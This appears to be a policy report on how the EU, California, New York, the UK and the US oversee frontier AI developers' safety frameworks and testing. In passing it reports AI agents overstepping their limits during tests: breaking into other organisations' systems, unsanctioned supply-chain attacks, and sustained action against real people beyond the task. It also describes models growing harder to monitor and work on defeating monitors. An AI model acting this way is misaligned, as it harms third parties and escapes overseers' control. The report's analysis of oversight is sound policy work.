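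Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the first requests did not cover every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some (reported in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). A company that has already explained its method informally may therefore avoid a formal request, at least at first.

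In October, attention turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

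Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that by 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. Three days earlier, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk, citing a report in Rapporteur, writes that the office also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

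ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) explains why the first answers were not enough. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She added that requests for information always come first and formal investigations could follow. In November, campaign groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use every enforcement power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify providers' claims about their evaluation results.

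The inquiry has raised the legal question of whether the Act applies to risks that arise before a model is released. The lawyers in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts uphold that interpretation, providers will be responsible for containing the models they test as well as for the products they sell.

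The Commission has not published the requests, the replies or a full list of recipients. The Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and full frameworks and Model Reports may contain details that would help attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company defended an unusual method in its reply, or what the AI Office thought of it. A later developer with a similar idea would have no precedent to follow.

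Martino Lena (2026) suggests a partial remedy in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that the Code makes companies justify some of their decisions but lets them choose which judgements to explain and how fully. In her example, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, choosing to risk overstating the model's ability rather than understating it. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that every provider state what it decided at each one. This could help a developer with an unusual method, because the office could compare that developer's judgements with those of companies that use ordinary tests.

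### Filing in California and New York

California's process has fewer steps and makes more of the paperwork public. A large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The transparency report for each new model is also public.

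The company sends its incident reports and its quarterly summaries of risk from internal use directly to the Office of Emergency Services. It can set another reasonable schedule for the summaries by telling the office in writing. The company usually has 15 days to report an incident, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

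State law exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised information about incidents. Companies can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, give a reason where those concerns allow it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

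California has no counterpart to the technical compliance dialogue. A developer could write to the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General about an unfamiliar method, but neither has a procedure for approving one, and an encouraging reply would not rule out a lawsuit by the state. The developer's first formal step is to publish the method in its framework, which it must then follow. A cautious developer could try the method alongside ordinary tests and add it to the framework only after confirming that it could do what it promised.

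In New York, large frontier developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company and its main owners and must be renewed every two years. Filing it does not involve seeking approval for a safety method. However, the office will be dedicated to frontier developers and can make rules under the RAISE Act, so a developer could raise an unfamiliar method with officials whose main job is to oversee such companies. As in California, the office does not have to answer before the developer publishes its framework.

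### One document for two legal systems

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. In California, the document is the complete, binding framework that the law requires. In the European Union, it is a summary of a fuller framework that goes to the AI Office, so the public sees only an outline of what the regulator receives.

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European term and California's "catastrophic risk". OpenAI addresses the four risks that the Code specifies and places California's concerns within them. Loss of control, for example, includes a model acting on its own in ways that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation only because the Code specifies it.

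OpenAI's definition doesn't fully match California's. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California also counts serious injuries towards the 50, so an event that seriously injured hundreds of people but killed few would meet the state's definition without reaching OpenAI's figure. The word "includes" leaves room for other risks, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's numbers would misunderstand the state's threshold.

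One set of risk assessment results serves as both the Model Report in Europe and the transparency report in California, though only the European version needs a review every six months. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material updates, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally responsible for compliance in the EU.

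The older Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside the new document. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two texts share some thresholds. The highest of the three cyber tiers in the new framework closely matches the Critical level that Astra reached, for instance. They differ in several other ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
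|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Meeting legal duties in California and the EU |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal compute thresholds | Models that meet the two laws' definitions |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for cyber, weapons and loss of control; none yet for manipulation |
| Consequence of a higher level | High requires safeguards before deployment; Critical also requires them during development | No fixed safeguards for each tier; OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

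OpenAI has named the newer document as its framework for California, so the state's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks applies most clearly to that one. The stricter rule on Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it keeps the two separate because the Preparedness Framework uses its own definitions and has to evolve with the science. That is reasonable, but the separation may also make it harder for the Attorney General to penalise OpenAI for breaking its more demanding commitments, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

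The wording on outside evaluators is similarly cautious. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and Virkkunen called it an obligation when she explained the August requests. The fuller framework that the AI Office receives may commit OpenAI more firmly, but California has little to enforce in the public text.

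OpenAI also argues in this document that many risks from harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", by which it means measures such as monitoring after release instead of model evaluation before it. The argument is partly persuasive, because an influence campaign depends on how many accounts and messages an operator can coordinate, and testing one model in isolation may reveal little about that. However, monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has begun.

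OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers, although the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk. The document may show how a developer can introduce an unfamiliar method by describing it openly, labelling it provisional and keeping conventional evaluations for the other risks. The AI Office has not said publicly whether it accepts the argument.

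## Government testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British government cannot make an AI company hand over a model for testing, and the federal testing programme in the United States is voluntary, at least officially. Companies take part for the expertise, for good relations with the government, or because they fear the consequences of refusing. When testing is by agreement, testers can consider evidence not covered by any statute, which may help a developer with an unusual safety method. But the developer has no right to a decision, and either side can change the terms.

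### What developers give UK AISI

In September 2025, the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing at them.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed four priorities for testing: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; the ability of agents to act in ways that limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. To test a model, its specialists either work through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.

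The AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as models' abilities. Its list of publications includes a July 2026 report on attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies run internally. In October the institute assessed a safeguard that developers build in during training, filtering the data that a biological model learns from. The filtering worked on open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download, but further training could weaken it. A developer that claimed its own training method removed a danger could ask for a similar study and use a good result as evidence.

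Britain's AI Security Institute shares its findings with companies through day-to-day contact. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says these findings help companies strengthen safeguards and make decisions about release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill for access.

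It also publishes some results. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. OpenAI had released the model more than three weeks earlier.

### Access and the White House

The institute's access came into doubt in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that the report relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior American official. In a letter published the same month, UK AISI said that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

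The letter confirms that British testers lacked one important model, but it doesn't show that the White House was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

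On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them. He said the government had spent weeks working with American officials and the companies to keep its access, and that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

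Without such agreements, Britain's institute could still test open-weight models, which it does not need permission to download and test. When it compared models on cyber tasks, it found that two recent open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it could test only open models, it would therefore learn about new hacking abilities months after companies had released closed models that had them.

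Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covering the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government would learn more about what goes wrong if incidents had to be reported, but a reporting duty would not in itself entitle UK AISI to test a model.

### From testing models to shaping how companies build them

On the same day as Narayan's speech, the AI Security Institute set out a broader role for itself in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices that developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It called for new technical practices and controls in response. This followed the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and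 standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

The institute wants to develop these practices with companies and other technical bodies, including CAISSI. The agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards. The institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, so for now a developer can ignore the practices without penalty.

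This develops an idea from 2024, when the institute wrote that a more sophisticated approach would test a model throughout its life, for example when it outperformed earlier models during training or when its developer gave it new tools. But more frequent testing would not have prevented the institute's own accident in 2026. During a cyber evaluation, it had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task.

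The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsidering the design of its tests and their environments. The institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. A model's score would not reflect any of these controls, so a tester could measure hacking ability accurately and still let the model attack someone during the test.

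Controls during development would therefore supplement model evaluation, and the institute has not proposed them as a replacement. But the project may be the best opportunity in Britain for a developer with an unfamiliar method, who can present it before anyone writes a standard that excludes it.

### The June order and two restricted models

President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI in June 2026. Dean Ball, who worked in the White House and contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order's nominally voluntary testing programme was really a system of involuntary licensing.

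Ball cited the treatment of two models as evidence. The administration had revoked public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's latest frontier model at the time, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request.

Ball objected most strongly to the lack of criteria. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could broadly release a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard, and he doubted they could write a good one soon. Senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of his appointment, and the other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period.

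Ball's claim is about the order's effect, since by his own account the order presented the programme as voluntary. Revoking public access to Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with a voluntary programme. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear, because a company can in principle refuse a request. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose public access to its main product, and may not have felt free to refuse.

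Two other publications lend some support to the complaint about unpublished criteria. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that the United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June, alongside the evaluations at the Commerce Department's centre. Outsiders cannot check a model, or the government's decision about it, against a classified benchmark. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, found that the companies' September accord with the White House did not explain when, how or on what grounds the government could intervene.

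Ball's prediction that officials would keep refusing has proved less accurate. OpenAI released Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, in September, although it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities. Officials may have become more comfortable with such releases, or they may have applied a standard that the public has not seen. It is unclear what Anthropic or OpenAI had to show to get the earlier restrictions lifted, so other developers cannot learn from either case what evidence would be enough.

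Ball may not be a neutral observer. He says the essay is not OpenAI's view, which suggests a connection with one of the two companies. But he accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate, and blames earlier advisers for dismissing them.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 with very tight safeguards, and Ball also thinks that data from large-scale use would have let the company loosen them without making the model less safe. If he is right, a government that withholds a model from the public until its developer proves it safe also prevents the developer from collecting some of the evidence it needs. But some failures would do serious harm before the developer could learn from them. A gradual release, starting with a small group, would produce some of the same evidence at lower risk.

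### What a developer could have submitted

In June 2026, a developer with a model about as capable as Mythos and a new way of preventing misuse could have offered the model to the Commerce Department's centre under a voluntary agreement, with a description of the method and test results with the safeguard switched on and off. The centre could have evaluated the model, but it had no authority to approve a release. The classified programme may have had more influence over whether the model was released, but developers had no public guidance on what to send it or how officials would weigh an unfamiliar kind of argument.

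An informal system can in theory consider any evidence, but a developer that doesn't know the criteria takes a large risk by relying on something new. Most companies would probably submit the results of ordinary capability tests, which officials already know how to read. SB 53 is easier to work with in this respect, because a developer can at least see which topics its framework must cover.

Ball also says delay is costly because companies recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. A developer that spent three months persuading officials to accept a new kind of proof could lose much of that early income even if it eventually succeeded, so it would have good reason to run the conventional tests first.

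The Commerce Department's work on voluntary guidance offers a slower route. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST consortium commented on new federal guidance through a task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. A developer with a new way of containing agents could try to influence later guidance through such a group, but that would do little for a model already waiting for release.

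### OpenAI's plan for mandatory testing

OpenAI published its own proposal shortly after the executive order. The proposal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, calls for CAISSI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Evaluation would be mandatory, and the centre would recommend safeguards, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments".

The rest of the plan would write the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including independent audits, into federal law. In return, Congress would override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. OpenAI also wants the centre to give urgent attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

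Ball welcomed the proposal. He argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to keep evaluation from turning into licensing. A company could see what the government tested and publicly disagree with its advice.

According to a summary that thezvi quotes, the plan calls for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" but does not specify clearly what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release. Thezvi thinks that fines of a million dollars would be far too small for companies of this size, and worries that a federal government with sole responsibility might enforce the law selectively or not at all. OpenAI would benefit because it would face one set of rules instead of several and would keep the final decision on release.

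The blueprint would be stricter than current state law for developers that prefer another way of showing safety, because the government would test the most capable models regardless. A developer could present its method to CAISSI as a safeguard, and the centre might then recommend fewer additional measures, but the government would still test the model.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a later document on cyber defence, OpenAI again asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It also cited the Hugging Face incident in arguing that governments should require developers, and the companies that host or run models, to secure the systems they control.

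### Federal practices for tests that go wrong

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or evaluate AI agents. CAISSI developed them with the NSA and CISA. The practices are closer than the June order to a statement of what the government considers good conduct by developers.

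The agencies define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. SI stands for super intelligence, a term that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this kind of incident, where the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target. An unauthorised payment could count even if the agent hacked nothing. If an attacker tricked the agent, for instance by hiding commands in text it read, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

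The practices cover five stages, which a company might go through as follows when it tests an agent's hacking skills:

- **Preparation.** The company assesses the risk, and senior leaders decide whether to accept it. Engineers give the agent as little access as the task allows and send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They assume that the agent will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.
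- **Detection.** Monitors follow the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the surrounding network. Staff plant "canaries", which are markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. They also protect the monitors, because an agent's output could contain an attack on them.
- **Response.** The company stops the run, pauses similar agents and preserves the model and its logs. People check the main facts, with help from models outside the agent's own family.
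- **Recovery.** Before restarting, staff might replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. If it happened during training, they avoid corrections that would teach the model to hide such behaviour.
- **Reporting.** The company tells everyone affected and makes any report that the law requires. It can then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA.

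According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies had in mind especially capable, unreleased agents, which often have reduced safeguards. They also want outside auditors to assess the controls. A developer could therefore present evidence about its organisation, such as the results of shutdown drills or of attacks on its own monitors, alongside evidence about the model.

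That evidence would make evaluation safer but could not replace it. A well-contained test still has to measure what the model can do, and good containment inside a company reveals little about what customers could do with the released product.

The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. A company that used a different form of containment might then have to explain why its method was at least as good.

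### The White House accord

The accord that leading AI companies made with the White House on 29 September 2026 covers how each company governs itself. The Cato Institute calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists four promises. Each company will adopt strong internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and will give an internal team the authority to implement those controls. An external auditor will evaluate how well the company has done both. An independent board committee will oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

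The accord is voluntary, but breaking it could have legal consequences. The Cato Institute notes that because the companies made their promises in public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish those that fail to keep them. This would work best for a clear failure, such as never hiring an auditor. It would be much harder to show that a company's internal controls were not "robust", because the accord leaves companies much room to decide what the word means.

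Companies may choose their auditors, who do not need a government licence. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because the government cannot use licensing to impose one way of working. But a company could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient. The idea is similar to the independent verifiers that some members of Congress want to create.

The accord leaves more room than the other American arrangements for a method other than capability testing. Its promise to monitor capabilities and behaviour does not appear to prescribe a test, and an auditor could in principle examine a safety case or an unusual design as one of the company's controls. But the auditor would be checking whether the company had put its controls in place, not whether the model was safe.

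### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a model late and for a short time. Leading developers have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could see training, internal use and the decisions leading up to a release.

An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put a similar arrangement under government oversight. It is modeled on the close federal oversight of banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies and verify their safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would first have six months to draw up and publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level.

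The scale would give examiners a standard to check against, which the companies' own pledge does not obviously provide. Under a voluntary arrangement, an examiner who finds a problem may only be able to tell the company. Even with a scale, someone would have to determine a model's level, almost certainly by testing its capabilities. A developer could perhaps persuade a resident examiner that its design achieved the purpose of a required safeguard in a different way, but it would still need the evaluation that determined the level.

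Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside AI laboratories. The AI Office can already demand access to a model and evaluate it, but a team on site could see how a company trained the model and what happened in internal tests. For an unfamiliar system, officials could learn more this way than from a finished report, because the developer could show them how its method worked while the method could still be changed. The team's observations would add to the evaluation the AI Act requires, but could not replace it.

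## How reviewers judge whether a framework is adequate

A developer can publish a complete safety framework, follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a framework promises to hold back any model that correctly answers more than 90% of the SecureBio virology questions that OpenAI uses. Experts average about 22% on those questions. The developer could release a model that scored 85%, far above a strong expert's score, without violating the framework.

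Reviewers can check whether a framework covers every topic the law lists, whether the developer follows it, and whether following it would keep the risk acceptable. These are checks of coverage, compliance and adequacy. The 90% threshold would pass the first two, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by checking adequacy.

Anyone with a list of SB 53's ten topics can check whether a published framework covers them. Checking compliance takes evidence from inside the company, such as test records. To judge adequacy, a reviewer has to understand the developer's technical methods and make a non-technical decision about how much risk is acceptable.

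### Which authority can ask what

The AI Office is the only authority supervising frontier developers that has the legal power to examine all three. A company that has signed the Code of Practice sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the office, which can also test the model.

Such a justification can rest on a value judgement, as one of Martino Lena's examples shows. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and treated its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. Better tests might measure the loss of monitoring more precisely, but the AI Office would still have to decide how much loss to tolerate.

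The American state laws require a developer's framework to cover certain topics and require the developer to follow it. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that leaves out a required topic or departs from its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let him sue over a threshold that is too high. The Illinois audit verifies that companies keep their own commitments, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company whose commitments are weak.

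| Authority | Coverage | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though companies propose their own criteria first |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Not under SB 53; general law may allow it |
| New York authorities | Yes | Yes | Not under the RAISE Act itself; the new office can make rules |
| Illinois Attorney General | Yes | Yes, with a yearly independent audit | Not under SB 315 |
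| UK AISI and CAISSI | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

### Rules and principles

How hard it is to judge adequacy depends partly on how lawmakers word a requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules make it clearer to companies how to comply and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date, whereas principles adapt better to new circumstances.

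The difference between a rule and a principle matters most to a developer with a new method. A model might know a great deal of virology but be available to customers only through a tightly restricted interface. A rule that every model must score below 31% on the virology questions would exclude it, however good the interface was. Under a principle that a model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the interface was enough. But applying the principle requires a reviewer who can work out whether an attacker could get round the interface or steal the model, while an official can apply the rule by comparing two numbers.

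Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build expertise. They expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, and they think the right level of detail may vary by requirement. In California, the level of detail already differs between incident deadlines and capability thresholds.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these are wrong. One is that regulators are better able to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. This is doubtful for unfamiliar methods, because a regulator with few specialists may find it easier to copy a respected test into a rule than to assess a new kind of argument. Another assumption is that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI probably can,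 but a small company with one product and an unusual design might not survive a long dispute about what a principle means.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Reviewers without legal powers can also judge frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The team, from the research group SaferAI, took the criteria from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the study. That proposal adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

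Under the proposal, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and promises that the safeguards will meet the standard if a model shows the sign. For example, it might promise that once a model beats experts on virology questions, its filters will stop 99 out of 100 attempts by skilled testers to get dangerous help. If it cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment. The company must also explain why this combination of sign and standard keeps risk within its tolerance.

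The researchers gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A framework that did not mention a practice scored zero for it, and a commitment phrased as "we may consider" scored lower than one phrased as "we will". They weighted individual criteria by how important they judged them to be and gave equal weight to four broad areas. Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

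Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion. This was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying the best of what its competitors already promise.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
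|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, which suggests that the best companies also lack good methods for it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This makes adequacy hard to judge, because a reviewer cannot check a safeguard against a limit the company has never stated. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not already on its list. For loss of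 control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

The best governance scores are high, but the median is low, so good practices exist and few companies have adopted them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and they scored only what companies had written, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages only 18% of its risk. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well on detailed promises that it broke. They give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The criteria also give credit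 for having a practice, whether or not it is any good, so the 90% virology threshold would earn some credit simply for being a threshold.

The rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments count things such as published safety research. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Some of their scores are now out of date because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed.

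On some of the study's criteria, a company could earn full marks in more than one way, for example by bringing in outside evaluators when its own evaluations were not robust. But the criteria still include thresholds and safeguards matched to them. A framework based on an unfamiliar method would probably lose marks for lacking these, even if the method worked better.

### A checklist for who is responsible

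Officials can check a company's governance without settling how dangerous its model is. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure requires a company to allocate responsibility for four tasks: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe the allocation in its framework. Two further measures cover resources (including staff, money and computing power) and a healthy risk culture.

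The report reaches its recommendations by ordinary legal interpretation, considering first the plain meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the provision. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality, which rules out demands greater than the purpose needs, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives the provision real effect. It compares the resulting interpretation with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses that interpretation to set out priorities for companies and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist.

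Reviewers can interpret a term such as "risk assurance" by considering its context and purpose. The Code lists assurance separately from ownership, which suggests that a different person should do it, although the words alone might mean only that someone in the company confirms that its controls are effective. Assurance would also fail its purpose if the career of the person providing it depended on the product launching on time. A reviewer could therefore ask whether that person reports to someone other than the head of the product.

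The EU's Publications Office lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology as the author. The work is research with recommendations, and it does not amend the Code or bind the courts. A company that departed from the checklist would not automatically breach the Code. But the AI Office is part of the same directorate-general, and the Office's staff may well read Commitment 8 similarly.

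A developer with an unfamiliar system can use this kind of checklist as easily as any other developer, because responsibilities and budgets do not depend on how a model works. But good answers would show only that the company was well organised, so a reviewer would still need to assess the system.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

Judging whether a company has complied with its own framework can depend on how the reviewer interprets the wording. The first public complaint under California's SB 53 led to a dispute over what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework meant. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity under the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards for such models against misalignment, which includes deceiving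 people or hiding abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI denied this. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it intended to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, a result its experts confirmed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

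Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that the company could rule out autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI seems to have handled uncertainty about two risks differently. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cyber threshold, but treated it as High anyway. The company had no definitive test for autonomy either, yet it concluded that the model lacked the ability. A company may have good reasons for being more cautious about one risk than another, but a reviewer should ask what they are.

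Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied its misalignment safeguards, this time to models it was using internally at large scale.

In September, the Midas Project made another complaint, about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The group said OpenAI had not published the framework's risk tiers for the preview and full versions of GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report that relays Fortune's coverage. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said has no separate assessment of loss of control.

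OpenAI rejected this complaint too, saying it complies with California law and publishes its results in system cards and frameworks. The Midas Project's evidence covers only public documents, so OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally. But SB 53 requires the summary of assessments to be public, so assigning them internally might not be enough.

California does not appear to have announced a decision on any of these complaints. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Companies would have a reason to write ambiguous promises if a court let them clarify those promises when they release a model, but they might make fewer promises if courts read every doubtful phrase against them.

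### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

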